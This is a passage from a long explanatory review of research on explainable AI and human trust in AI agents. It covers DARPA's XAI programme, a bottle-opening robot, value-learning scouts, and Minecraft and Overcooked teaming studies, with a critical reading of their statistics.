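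They ran the game with fewer enemies or none, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player elsewhere. The agent's score fell sharply every time, even though some of these changes should not have made the game harder and removing the enemies should have made it easier. The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule for choosing between moves. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who leaves the stage because the script says so and can't say what he would do in a different play.

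An observer taking the intentional stance would say the agent dodged because it wanted to get away. The observer would predict its moves well until something changed. An explanation system that always gave a sensible answer would have hidden the problem.

The team then tested other training methods and found that all of them had the same weakness to some extent, but more varied training helped. In CoinRun, a game that generates many different levels, a method that adjusts the policy directly (PPO) succeeded on 90% of new levels after training on 10,000 variants. The method used for the Amidar agent (DQN), which learns the values of actions, succeeded on 80%.

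### Explaining the agent to StarCraft players

The Charles River team built a separate causal model for agents that do respond consistently. Their software changed one feature of the situation at a time, recorded what the agent did, and learned which features influenced its choices. This is model induction based on experiments, not only on correlations in the agent's past behaviour.

The causal model also made it possible to explain a vision system's behaviour in everyday terms. The system takes in pixels, but a person wants to hear, for example, that it would have noticed a pedestrian in brighter clothes. The researchers therefore described each situation using features such as clothing colour, and learned how these features affected the system. The explanations still depend on which features the researchers choose.

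A harder problem was that many changes could alter the same decision. Philosophers illustrate this with flowers that die because nobody waters them. The flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them, and also if the Queen of England had, but only the gardener's failure to water them is a sensible explanation. Druce and colleagues could find counterfactuals that were true of the agent but had no general way to rank them by relevance. Winikoff's contrastive method solves part of this by letting the user name the alternative.

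The team tested its explanations in a small StarCraft II game. The player defended a base with two groups of five marines and could hand one group over to an AI helper. The helper did well in some situations and badly in others, so players had to learn when to use it. Each surviving marine was worth 20 points, so handing over a group at the wrong time could lose the player up to 100 points. After a game, players could review any of the helper's actions and see what had led to it. For example, the helper had attacked one location because of the marines' health and the number of enemies in the top half of the map.

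The researchers measured how people played alone, with the helper before any explanation, and with the helper after explanations. The explanations improved players' mental models and performance. Practice may account for some of the gain because the explanations always came later, though the researchers found no significant improvement without explanations.

Participants in the same study had typically played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours and knew the computer opponents in commercial games. They applied expectations from those games to a helper that had learned in a completely different way. Druce and colleagues call some of the resulting mental models "fantastically wrong" and say they were often hard to change. They suggest that people quickly form simplified models because this usually lets them work with each other almost at once. The same habit can mislead them when they work with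 a machine that fails in unfamiliar ways.

An earlier version of the study had failed because the game was too complicated. Players had about an hour with the explanations, which was too short to cover the varied behaviour of a sophisticated agent, the kind that may need explanations most.

### What DARPA concluded

Matt Turek, who took over the programme in 2019, summed up its user studies in a 2021 presentation. About 12,700 people took part in them. Some 1,900 worked with a researcher in person or on a video call, and 10,800 went through the study on their own, for example on an online platform. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, draws several conclusions:

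- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions.
- Explanations improve performance only when the task is hard enough for people to need them.
- They help more when the AI is wrong, and are especially valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting them can make performance worse.
- Results can change over time as people use a system.

These findings fit much of the research on displays and BDI agents. In Harbers and colleagues' block-finding game, where the agent's purpose was often obvious, explanations did not improve speed. RoboLeader's longest messages made people's decisions worse.

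The number of participants makes the conclusions look firmer than they are. The 12,700 people were spread across many separate studies with different tasks, systems and measures, so they aren't one large sample. Turek's slide also cites a May 2019 report on the programme's first phase, so some of the conclusions may not draw on later studies.

The preference for explanations also has exceptions. Harvard Business School describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which people acted as loan officers for a private lender. They willingly used an AI system's predictions, but avoided explanations that would have made them face a conflict between their financial incentives and fairness.

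### Does explainability cost performance?

DARPA planned the programme on the assumption that the most accurate systems are the hardest to explain. Gunning's launch slides include a graph that shows deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method and decision trees as the reverse. But he labelled the explainability axis "notional", so the graph illustrated an expectation rather than measurements. Three years later, Gunning, Stefik and their co-authors wrote that researchers still had no common way to measure explainability.

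Some of the programme's own results went against the assumption. Researchers at Berkeley developed a technique called guided zoom, which checks whether an image classifier relies on the same kind of visual evidence as it did in training. If not, the technique can correct the answer. Its accuracy was higher than that of a conventional network on three sets of images that are hard to tell apart:

| Images | Conventional network | Guided zoom |
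|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

For birds, this reduced errors by about 15%. In the retrospective, Gunning and colleagues suggest that training a system to explain itself can help it learn, because the explanations give it more information about what matters, though they add that this may not always be true.

Guided zoom shows that tools developed for explanation can improve accuracy, but the bird classifier it improved is a neural network. Models simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish could still be less accurate, at least on tasks such as recognising images.

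The Amidar agent suggests a different objection to the graph. It performed well only on the test it had trained for. Because it had no general rule, it was inexplicable and failed in new situations. If performance includes coping with change, a lack of explainability can be a sign of poor performance. The trade-off in the Charles River experiments was between explainability and cost. MuZero, an agent that learns a model and plans ahead, was the best of three at balancing a pole for up to 50 steps, which was as far ahead as it planned. Druce and colleagues think such an agent would probably also be easier to explain, but they couldn't afford the computing power to run it on more complex games.

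### Do explanations produce calibrated trust?

Explanations can help people catch errors, as Turek reports, if they contain something people can check. If a system calls a wheelbarrow a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars, anyone looking at the picture can see the mistake. But people may accept an answer simply because it comes with a reason. *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020) warns that explanations can promote overreliance or undermine trust. In the earlier examples, Verhagen's participants relied more on a robot that explained itself, while some of Winikoff's were less confident in an agent's decision after reading a full explanation.

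Average performance can hide overreliance. Suppose that a person has to make 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an agent. Explanations make her more willing to accept its advice, both when it is right and when it is wrong. With invented acceptance rates, the results might be:

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct decisions if the agent is right 80 times | Correct decisions if it is right 50 times |
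|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80% | 40% | 76 | 70 |
| With explanations | 90% | 60% | 80 | 65 |

When the agent is right 80 times out of 100, the person with explanations makes 72 correct decisions by accepting good advice and 8 by rejecting bad advice. Her total rises from 76 to 80, but she rejects only 8 of the 20 wrong answers, compared with 12 before. If the agent moves to unfamiliar conditions and is right only half the time, the same explanations reduce her score from 70 to 65, which researchers would miss if they tested only the reliable agent.

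Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions still give mixed results, with some finding gains, some no effect and some harm. A person advised by an accurate system will usually do better than a person working alone, even if the explanations are worthless. To measure the explanations' effect, researchers therefore have to compare people who see the advice with explanations to people who see the same advice without them, as DARPA's framework required.

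A person can also understand a system without knowing when it is right. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare developed explanations for software that checks medical images for collapsed lungs. The software shows the radiologist similar images that it has learned to classify as having the condition or not. In a user study, radiologists could predict the software's answer better than they could identify the condition. They had a good mental model of the software, which was one of DARPA's goals, but a radiologist who can predict the software's answer may still not know whether to believe it.

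Turek also reports that users trusted a self-driving car more when it could take advice from them than when it only explained itself. The advice, given as written rules, also made the car safer, so the extra trust may have been justified. But a rise in trust doesn't by itself show that trust is better calibrated. Researchers would have to check whether trust in the car rose only in situations where the advice had improved its driving.

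## A robot that opened medicine bottles and explained itself in symbols and touch

The UCLA team in DARPA's programme taught a two-armed robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. The team then tested whether people trusted the robot more and predicted its actions better when they could see how it chose each step. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) reports both the training and the tests.

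Safety caps suit a study of explanation because the force needed to open them is hard to see. A video of someone opening a push-and-twist cap shows the hand turning, but not how hard it presses. A robot that copied only the visible movement would leave the cap locked. A person watching the robot can't see how hard it presses either, and may not be able to tell why one attempt worked and another failed.

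### Learning from a glove

The researchers had people open bottles while wearing a glove that recorded forces that don't show up on video. The glove had 26 force sensors on the palm and fingers and 15 motion sensors that tracked the pose of the hand. They collected 64 demonstrations on three bottles: 29 with an ordinary cap, 23 with a push-and-twist cap, and 12 with a cap that opens only when pinched at the right points. They divided each demonstration into labelled steps, such as approach, grasp, push, twist and pull.

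An algorithm then built a grammar from the labelled steps. The grammar treats actions as words and a successful way of opening a bottle as a sentence. Some of its rules list steps in a fixed order, and others list alternatives, each with a probability learned from the demonstrations. After a grasp, for example, the next step might be a push with probability 0.6 or a pinch with probability 0.4. The rules can combine into sequences that nobody demonstrated, but they can't produce a new kind of action, because the researchers designed each basic movement by hand.

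When the robot used only the grammar, it chose its next action at random according to these probabilities, because always following the most likely sequence would have left it no flexibility. But the grammar contains no information about touch, so the robot could not tell by feel whether a cap needed to be pushed or pinched.

The robot's second model used forces. A gripper has fewer fingers than a hand and different sensors, so the robot could not simply copy the readings from the glove. The researchers trained three neural networks to get round this:

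1. The first compressed 80 numbers describing a person's hand at the end of an action (26 forces and 54 measurements of pose) into a code of eight numbers.
2. The second converted the robot's own readings, which were the gripper's position and three forces, into the same code. It learned to do this from robot and human actions that had the same effect on the bottle.
3. The third took the code and the current action, and gave a probability for each possible next action.

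This let the robot estimate what a person would do next if their hand were in an equivalent state. But on its own, this model used only the current action and forces, so it could lose track of the robot's place in a long sequence.

### Combining the two

The combined system chooses the action with the highest probability given the steps so far, the current forces and the grammar. With figures that simplify an illustration in the paper, the choice after a grasp might look like this:

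| Next action | Probability from the grammar | Probability from the forces | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 20% |
| Pinch | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 80% |
| Twist | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |

A push is more likely under the grammar alone, but the forces are strong evidence for a pinch, so the robot pinches. It will not twist yet, whatever the forces are, because no sentence in this grammar has a twist straight after a grasp. The full algorithm, a generalized Earley parser, combines the grammar and the forces in this way for whole sequences of actions. After each action, it discards every sequence that doesn't match what the robot has just done.

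The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times with the grammar alone, 31 times with the force model alone and 31 times with both. Three of the bottles had been used in the demonstrations and two were new. The combination had the highest success rate on every bottle. Across all five, it succeeded significantly more often than the grammar alone (*p* = 0.0015) and the force model alone (*p* < 0.001), which did not differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.72).

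The paper's text gives no percentages for these comparisons. If the tests pooled all 155 attempts with each version, the reported statistics imply that the combination's success rate was at most about 20 percentage points higher.

The grammar did slightly better than the force model on the ordinary cap, but the force model did better on the pinch-and-twist cap, where the robot needed touch to find the right action. On the new bottles, the grammar worked about as well as it had on similar old ones, but the force model did much worse because the new caps produced different forces.

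### Five ways of watching the robot

For the second part of the study, the researchers recruited 163 psychology students and assigned each at random to one of five groups. They later removed 13 from the analysis for failing a test of whether they understood the picture of the forces, which left 30 in each group. Everyone watched the same two videos of the robot, one in which it opened a bottle and one in which it failed to open the same bottle. The groups differed in what appeared beside the videos:

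- **No explanation:** nothing.
- **Symbolic:** the robot's plan as a diagram of steps, which updated as the robot acted.
- **Force:** a picture of the gripper whose palm changed from green to red as it pressed harder.
- **Both:** the plan and the force picture together.
- **Text:** a short summary after the video ended.

The researchers wrote the text summaries themselves, based on the robot's plan. *Learning How and Why* (Edmonds, 2021) reproduces one example, which attributes the robot's success to pushing the cap three times and twisting it twice. The summary names these actions but doesn't explain that pushing the cap releases the lock.

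After the videos, the students rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted or believed that the robot had the ability to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new, successful attempt without any explanation. The video stopped after each action, and they chose the robot's next one from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. Edmonds and colleagues give the average results for each group:

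| Explanation | Trust (0–100) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Symbolic | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Force | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Both | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Students who saw the symbolic plan, with or without the force picture, trusted the robot significantly more than those who saw no explanation or only text. They also predicted its actions better than those who saw no explanation. The force picture alone had no significant effect on either measure. Text improved predictions but not trust.

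The results for prediction are firmer than those for trust. The five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons on each measure, and the researchers applied the usual threshold of 0.05 to each one. A strict correction for multiple comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.005. The gains in prediction from the symbolic plan (*p* = 0.004) and from both panels (*p* = 0.002) would still be significant, but none of the differences in trust would be, since the smallest *p* value was 0.019.

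The prediction test may also have favoured the symbolic plan. The students had to choose from a list of named actions, and the plan had shown them those actions in order. A question about whether the cap had come unlocked might have favoured students who had seen the forces.

### Trust and the parts that do the work

Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a robot that contribute most to its performance are not necessarily the ones whose explanations people trust most. The clearest example is the pinch-and-twist bottle, which the force model was better at opening than the grammar, yet showing people the forces did not significantly raise their trust.

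Other results weaken this contrast. Across all five bottles, the two models performed about equally well. Only the symbolic plan's trust rating was significantly higher than the rating without an explanation, but it was not significantly higher than the force picture's. The problem may also be the picture's design rather than the use of forces to explain, because a patch of colour shows how hard the gripper is pressing but not how much pressure the lock needs.

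The study shows that trust ratings are a poor guide to what people have understood. Students who read the text predicted the robot's actions better than those who saw no explanation, but their average trust was the lowest of any group. Someone who looked only at the trust ratings would have thought the text useless. They would also have seen little reason to keep the force picture, since adding it to the plan raised trust by less than a point. But a supervisor might need that picture to see that the gripper is pressing too lightly to release the lock.

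The ratings also do not show whether the extra trust was justified. Every group saw the same robot succeed once and fail once, so showing both panels raised average trust by about 11 points without making the robot more reliable. A rating of 82.6 might be too low for an ordinary cap or too high for a difficult one. The researchers did not compare the ratings with how often the robot opened the bottle.

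They treated correct predictions as a second measure of trust because people trust a machine more when they can predict what it will do. UCLA Samueli's *In Robots We Trust?* (2019), the university's announcement of the study, reports that the students who predicted the robot accurately also trusted it most. The text group did not fit this pattern. People may also predict what a machine will do without knowing whether to believe it, as with the collapsed-lung software, so prediction is better evidence of a good mental model than of trust.

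### Watching and working

The students only watched short videos of one robot doing one task. They did not depend on the robot, had no other task to attend to and lost nothing if they trusted it wrongly. The prediction test used a successful attempt, so it could not show whether the students would have predicted a failure, which would matter more to a nurse deciding whether to step in.

Trust after two videos may not last either. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, found that the effect of an explanation on trust shrank as people saw more trials. They gave supervisors a second task to measure trust through their behaviour as well as their answers, and the behaviour showed changes that the supervisors did not report in surveys.

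Another way to measure trust is to let people decide whether to use the robot. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes an experiment in which people choose on each trial whether a robot delivers medicine by itself or they steer it by remote control. They also have to count medicines, and steering takes time away from that. If the robot fails, it gives a short explanation, a long one, an apology with a promise, or a denial. Researchers can compare each choice with the robot's performance, which they can't do with a general rating of trust.

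A robot can also combine an explanation with behaviour that is easy to read. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* describes an experiment that varied a robot's explainability, legibility and predictability separately. All three affected how much people accepted the robot and trusted it to perform well. Explainability and legibility also affected moral trust, but predictability did not. The researchers found no sign that the effect of one depended on the others, so a robot that moves legibly may still gain from explaining itself. The experiment again measured what people said about the robot, and the bottle study gives reason to test their understanding separately.

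### Scouts that learn what their commander wants

In the bottle study, information went only from the robot to the person. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) argues that calibrated trust requires the robot to interpret people correctly as well as communicate its own goals. Several of the UCLA researchers had already tested a version of this with simulated robots. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a browser game in which a person commands three scouts that must find a safe path across an unknown map.

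The scouts have four other aims: to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map and collect resources. The commander sees how much each aim counts, as percentages that add up to 100, but can't tell the scouts, who start by assuming that each aim counts for 25%. In every round, each scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts then revise their estimate of the percentages and move. Each scout proposes only one route per round, so the commander can't steer them by rejecting routes until the right one comes up.

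The scouts learn by assuming that people tend to accept routes that serve their priorities:

*P(accept)* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*β* × advantage))

The advantage is how much better the team's plan is with the proposed route than without it, after weighting each aim by its importance. The number *β* sets how consistently the commander is assumed to choose the better option. Suppose *β* is 1 and a detour would gain 4 units of resources but lose 2 units of time. If both aims have a weight of 0.25, the advantage is 0.5 and the chance of rejection is 38%. If time has a weight of 0.6 and resources 0.1, the advantage is −0.8 and the chance of rejection is 69%. When the commander rejects the detour, the scouts therefore give more weight to time and less to resources.

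They also assume that the commander is trying to teach them. Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers, and the scouts work out how each would have changed their estimate. They model the commander's choice as

*P(answers)* ∝ exp(−*β₂* × squared distance)

where the distance is between the weights the scouts would hold after those answers and the true weights, and *β₂* sets how strongly the commander prefers the most helpful answers. The scouts don't know the true weights, so they use their first revised estimate as a stand-in. They then adjust it further according to how the answers they received differ from those they might have received. People draw similar inferences in conversation. Someone who asks for warm coffee probably doesn't want it hot, or they would have said so.

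Yuan and colleagues had the scouts propose the routes they currently thought best. The scouts could have learned fastest by proposing the routes they were least sure about, but this would have made them look unreliable and hidden their priorities. If all three routes avoid the suspicious devices, a commander who cares about those devices can see that the scouts have misunderstood.

### What the explanations changed

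The researchers analysed 135 students in three equal groups, after removing 19 people who failed attention checks and 13 whose results were outliers. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also saw a brief explanation of each route's main benefit, such as being among the best 1% for saving time. The third saw a full explanation, which added the route's drawbacks and how the scouts' priorities had changed.

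Every few proposals, the students estimated the scouts' current priorities. The researchers used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings, to score these estimates and the scouts' own estimates of the true priorities. τ is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Four aims form six pairs, so if two rankings without ties agree on the order of five pairs and disagree on one, τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

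The scouts learned more from people who received explanations. Their estimates of the true priorities reached a τ of about 0.2 with routes alone, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones, though the difference between brief and full was not significant. Commanders could only accept or reject, so a brief explanation may have been enough for them to choose well.

Students who received full explanations estimated the scouts' priorities more accurately than either of the other groups from the middle of the game onwards. The full explanations described how those priorities had changed, so the test partly measured whether students had read them. But brief explanations, which gave only a route's main benefit, also led to better estimates by the end of the game.

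Students who saw only the routes got no better at judging the scouts' priorities (*p* = 0.78), although a game averaged about 18 rounds of feedback. An observer can tell from an arm's path which of two cups it is reaching for, but a route across a map may serve several aims at once, so even a long record of routes may not show how much each aim counts.

Trust did not differ significantly between the three groups, even though explanations had improved understanding in both directions, so trust ratings alone would not have revealed the improvement. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people had little reason to distrust the scouts, which always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. The experiment does not show that better understanding improved task performance, a question they left for later work.

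The rules of the game also created some of the difficulty. The commander could see the exact percentages on the screen and could have passed them on in seconds if the game had allowed it, much as an operator can change the weights in a military planning system. Learning from approvals and refusals is more useful when people can't put their priorities into numbers, as often happens at home. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes household robots that use language models. These robots have to learn people's preferences and apply them to later chores within physical limits.

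## Explanations during joint play in Minecraft and Overcooked

The scouts in the UCLA team's game waited for their commander's answers, so she could read each explanation before the game continued. In many shared tasks, both partners act at the same time, and a person has to stop working to read an explanation. Researchers have used two video games, Minecraft and Overcooked, to find out when an explanation is worth that interruption.

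### A building partner in Minecraft

Minecraft players gather materials, make tools from them and build. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), each participant worked with a virtual robot to build a Minecraft house four levels high from 89 pieces. The robot gathered wood and stone, made tools and planks, and left its surplus in a shared chest, but only the participant could build. Participants couldn't send the robot messages, but a corner of their screen showed what it saw.

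The robot chose its actions with two small, hand-written decision trees. It used the first to guess what the person was doing, such as building or chopping wood. It used the second to choose its next job, based on that guess and on facts such as the amount of wood in the chest. Each tree had four possible answers and reached one after two questions. The researchers wrote five versions of the second tree, one for each phase of the building work.

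The researchers compared three displays:

- **No explanation:** the person saw only the two views of the game.
- **Status:** a short phrase gave each tree's current answer, for example that the person was building and the robot was chopping birch wood.
- **Decision tree:** the person saw the trees themselves, with the current path highlighted.

Both explanations are faithful because they come from the trees that controlled the robot. The status phrase gives only the robot's current job. The tree also shows what would make the robot switch jobs, so a player could work out that it will switch if she stops chopping and starts to build.

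In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes the researchers interrupted them with multiple-choice questions about the three parts of situation awareness.

| Part of situation awareness | Example of a question | Displays that improved the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | How many pieces of wood are in the chest? | Neither |
| Understanding | Does the robot consider the wood in the chest when it decides? | Both, and the tree more than the status phrase |
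| Anticipating | What will the robot do next if the person carries on as she is? | Only the tree |

The explanations probably did not help people perceive the situation because the two views of the game already showed it. The other results partly measure whether people had read the tree, since the tree contained the answers to many of the questions. The viewers also had nothing else to do.

### Help for slower players, delay for faster ones

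In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience each built the house once alone and then three times with the robot, once with each display, in random order. The researchers told them they would meet three different robots, although the program was the same each time.

The times for building alone fell into two clusters, 17 faster players (experts) and 13 slower ones (novices), and the displays affected the two groups differently. Novices finished sooner with the status phrases than with the tree or no explanation. The tree gave them no significant advantage over no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without. They also took longer when the display included the robot's guess about what they were doing than when it showed only how the robot chose its own job.

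Paleja and colleagues attribute both results to the attention a display takes. A novice who reads that the robot is chopping birch can fetch stone instead. The robot already behaved much as an experienced player would expect, so experts had less to learn from the display but still spent time looking at it. The time spent looking would also explain why the fuller display slowed them more.

Players' ratings of workload did not differ significantly between displays, so they don't directly support this account. The account could still be right, because a glance can take a second without feeling like an effort. However, the groups were small, and the researchers formed them after seeing how long people took to build alone. "Expert" here means one of the faster players in a sample aged 18 to 23.

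The first experiment measured awareness and the second measured speed, so they can't show whether the novices who finished sooner understood the robot better. The tree produced the best awareness in the first experiment, but not the best times for either group in the second.

People nevertheless liked the robot best with the tree. They rated it more intelligent than the robot without explanations, felt closer to it, and reported a better working alliance, a measure of how well they and the robot worked together. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, although explanations had slowed the experts down.

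### Letting people rewrite the agent's rules

A player who sees a bad rule in a decision tree would probably want to change it. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people do this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks fetch ingredients, put them in pots, and serve the soup when it is ready, and both receive the same points for each soup.

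The researchers worried that agents trained by reinforcement learning often ignore how their partner works. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, cooks can save time by passing onions across the central counter. When a person tried this with a publicly available agent, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining time and the team scored nothing. When the person followed the agent's habit of carrying everything around the ring, the team scored 40. In a larger kitchen, two hand-coded cooks scored 408 when they shared ingredients, while two that worked separately scored 306.

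The researchers used reinforcement learning to train their own agent, a decision tree. Large trees were easier to train than small ones but too big to read. The researchers therefore trained a tree with 256 leaves, then removed repeated questions and branches that no situation could reach. This reduced the tree to two leaves in one kitchen and three in another without changing the agent's behaviour.

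Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played four rounds in each of these kitchens. The groups differed in their agent and in what happened after each round:

- **Edit:** people could change the tree's questions, its actions and their probabilities, and expand it to as many as 16 endings.
- **Automatic update:** the agent trained for five minutes with a simulated partner based on the person's recent play, then showed its tree.
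- **View:** people saw a tree that stayed the same.
- **Hidden tree:** people played with the same fixed tree but never saw it.
- **Neural network:** people played with an opaque agent that had trained with a wide range of partners.

Seeing the tree without editing it did not measurably change scores. In the kitchen where cooks could choose whether to collaborate, people who edited the tree scored higher than people who could only see it, and the editors' scores rose over the four rounds. In the kitchen where a barrier forced the cooks to pass things to each other, editing had no significant advantage. The neural network scored highest in the kitchen with the barrier, and in the other kitchen it scored higher than every group except the editors. No group came near the 408 points of the hand-written cooks.

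The neural network was the stronger player from the start, so its lead doesn't show that transparency harms teamwork. In simulated games with artificial partners, it scored 403 to the tree's 315 in the kitchen with the barrier, and 295 to the tree's 171 in the one where collaboration was optional.

The editors' gain is also hard to interpret. A tree with three endings leaves much room for improvement, so the editors may have scored higher because they had programmed a better cook, not because they could predict it better. Still, they needed some understanding of the tree to improve it. In the kitchen where collaboration was optional, people who already knew about decision trees improved more. Ratings of the editing screen varied widely, from good to poor. Paleja and colleagues suggest that it might be easier to instruct an agent in ordinary language.

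### A cooking agent with named subtasks

The agent that Fernandes and Sardinha tested in Overcooked gives explanations in ordinary language. Its policy has two layers. A manager picks one of twelve subtasks, such as taking an onion from the dispenser, putting it in a pot or serving soup. The twelfth covers waiting and anything unclear. A worker then chooses the individual moves to carry out the subtask.

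The design comes from *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025), which aimed to have agents divide a task the way people do when they coordinate. During training, the worker received one subtask at a time. Each attempt ended when the worker used the game's "interact" action, for example to pick something up, or when time ran out. The worker gained a point for completing the right subtask and lost one otherwise. The subtask's name is informative because the worker learned to do what it describes.

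Fernandes and Sardinha used the trained workers from that project and trained a new manager by having it play with a copy of itself. A message based on the current subtask is faithful, but the choice it reports lasts only one time step. The game ran at ten steps per second, so the agent could announce it was fetching an onion and go for a dish a moment later.

### Deciding when to speak

In a pilot test, eight graduate students saw a new message at every step. They couldn't keep up, and many of the manager's changes were too brief to matter to a teammate. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore let the agent send a message only when one of four triggers applied:

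| Trigger | When it applies | How the message might begin |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The person is on the tile the agent wants to reach, or one tile from its path | "Excuse me, I want to…" |
| Critical path | The agent chooses a subtask that the soup depends on, such as adding the last onion | "I'll…" |
| Distance | The agent has walked a set number of tiles since its last message | "I'm going to…" |
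| Subtask change | The manager switches to another subtask | "Now I'll…" |

The agent had to wait six seconds after each message before it could send another. This limited it to about 13 messages in an 80-second round, in which the manager made 800 choices. Written messages stayed on the screen for four seconds, during which the manager made another 40 choices, so a message could be out of date while the player was still reading it. The wait applied whatever had triggered the last message, so a routine announcement about a long walk could delay a request to get out of the way.

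The right timing may also change as people get used to an agent. Fernandes and Sardinha cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a person secretly played the AI teammate. Participants liked getting information from the teammate without having to ask, but too many messages distracted them, especially once the team had settled into a routine. The cooking agent, however, used the same triggers in every round.

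### Silence, text and speech

Thirty-eight people played four 80-second rounds with the agent in a kitchen built around a central counter. The agent sent no messages to 14 of them, displayed messages in a bar at the bottom of the screen for another 14, and spoke the same words in a synthetic voice to the other 10. Most participants were experienced players, who rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average.

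| | Silence | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Average improvement per round | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |
| How human-like the agent seemed (1–5) | 3.16 | 3.11 | 2.44 |

The two groups with explanations scored 114 points on average, compared with 125 for the group without them (*p* = 0.136). The 95% confidence interval implied by these figures runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but explanations could have helped slightly, had no effect, or lowered scores substantially. Fernandes and Sardinha note that the lower scores fit the earlier result for Minecraft experts. The comparison is loose, because their study had no novice group and players rated their experience with video games in general, not their skill at this one.

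People who received explanations improved faster, by 9.3 points per round against 4.6, but this difference was not significant either (*p* = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to an agent. But the groups with explanations may simply have started lower. If the scores in the table are averages over all four rounds, steady improvement at these rates would have taken the silent group from about 118 to 132 points and the speech group from about 99 to 133. The messages may have distracted people at first, or the speech group may have included weaker players by chance. A first round without messages would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

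Text and speech produced almost the same scores, and workload ratings did not differ significantly. Fernandes and Sardinha had expected speech to be easier to follow, because players need their eyes for the game. They conclude that speech did not reduce the felt bond by demanding more mental effort, but the comparison can't rule this out because it involved only 24 people and could reliably detect only very large differences.

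### Whether speech makes a promise

Only the felt bond differed clearly between the groups. It was lower with speech than with silence (*p* < 0.001) or text (*p* = 0.017), while text and silence did not differ significantly. This goes against the usual finding that people like an agent better when it explains itself, as players did in Harbers and colleagues' block-finding game and in Minecraft.

Fernandes and Sardinha think speech makes the agent seem like a partner who means what it says. When a human teammate says "I'll get the onion", others arrange their work around it. The cooking agent might say the same thing and drop the task a tenth of a second later, and people who heard it would feel let down. A silent agent that switches tasks has not led anyone to expect otherwise.

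Some of the comments support this. One participant told Fernandes and Sardinha that in the last two rounds the agent often announced one task and then did another. But this participant was in the text group, so the mismatch was noticeable in writing too. A participant in the speech group had expected to become more synchronised with the agent over time, but felt that it got in the way more each round. Another said that the agent cooperated by announcing its next action, but that real coordination would have required the two of them to divide up the tasks.

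If people felt that the agent had broken its word, we might expect them to trust it less, but trust ratings hardly differed between the groups (*p* = 0.78). This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the trust scale had only two questions and people's answers to them were not very consistent.

Another explanation is that many people in the text group did not notice the messages. One participant saw them only in the last round, because they had been watching the middle of the screen. People who missed the messages could not be disappointed by them, so the text group may have been closer to a second silent group. More prominent text might then reduce the bond as much as speech did. If the voice itself implies a commitment, designers could avoid the problem by using text, but if the problem is any noticeable message that turns out wrong, they would have to change the agent or the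 message.

The voice and the wording may also have contributed. The voice came from each participant's own browser, so its quality varied. Some people may have felt nagged when they heard "Excuse me, I want to…" whenever they stood in the agent's way. One participant in the speech group would have preferred the agent to tell them plainly to move.

The statistical evidence for the lower bond is fairly good for such a small experiment. Fernandes and Sardinha compared the groups on 13 scales, so they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0038. The main test for the bond gave *p* = 0.003, just below the threshold, and a version that allows for the groups' unequal spread gave *p* < 0.001. The second result would remain significant even if the correction also covered their tests of performance and workload.

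The small speech group is a more serious concern. It had only ten people after exclusions, so a few unusual players could have changed its average considerably. The researchers recruited 41 people and excluded 3 for reasons such as failed attention checks or technical problems. They assigned people in blocks of six, two to each group, so at least two of the three exclusions must have come from the speech group.

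People who heard this agent probably felt less of a bond with it than people who played in silence, but the experiment can't show why. A better test would compare two speaking agents, one that keeps to its announced subtasks and one that often drops them, with silent versions of both. If broken commitments are the cause, speech should reduce the bond only with the agent that drops its subtasks.

### Keeping to what was said

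Fernandes and Sardinha recommend giving the manager a plan that lasts longer than one time step, so that it could keep to an announced subtask unless something important changed, as a BDI agent does with its intentions. This would make its messages more reliable, but an agent that keeps to its plan too firmly will cross the kitchen for an onion that its partner has already delivered. The manager would need rules for when to give up a subtask, and perhaps a way to tell its partner when it does.

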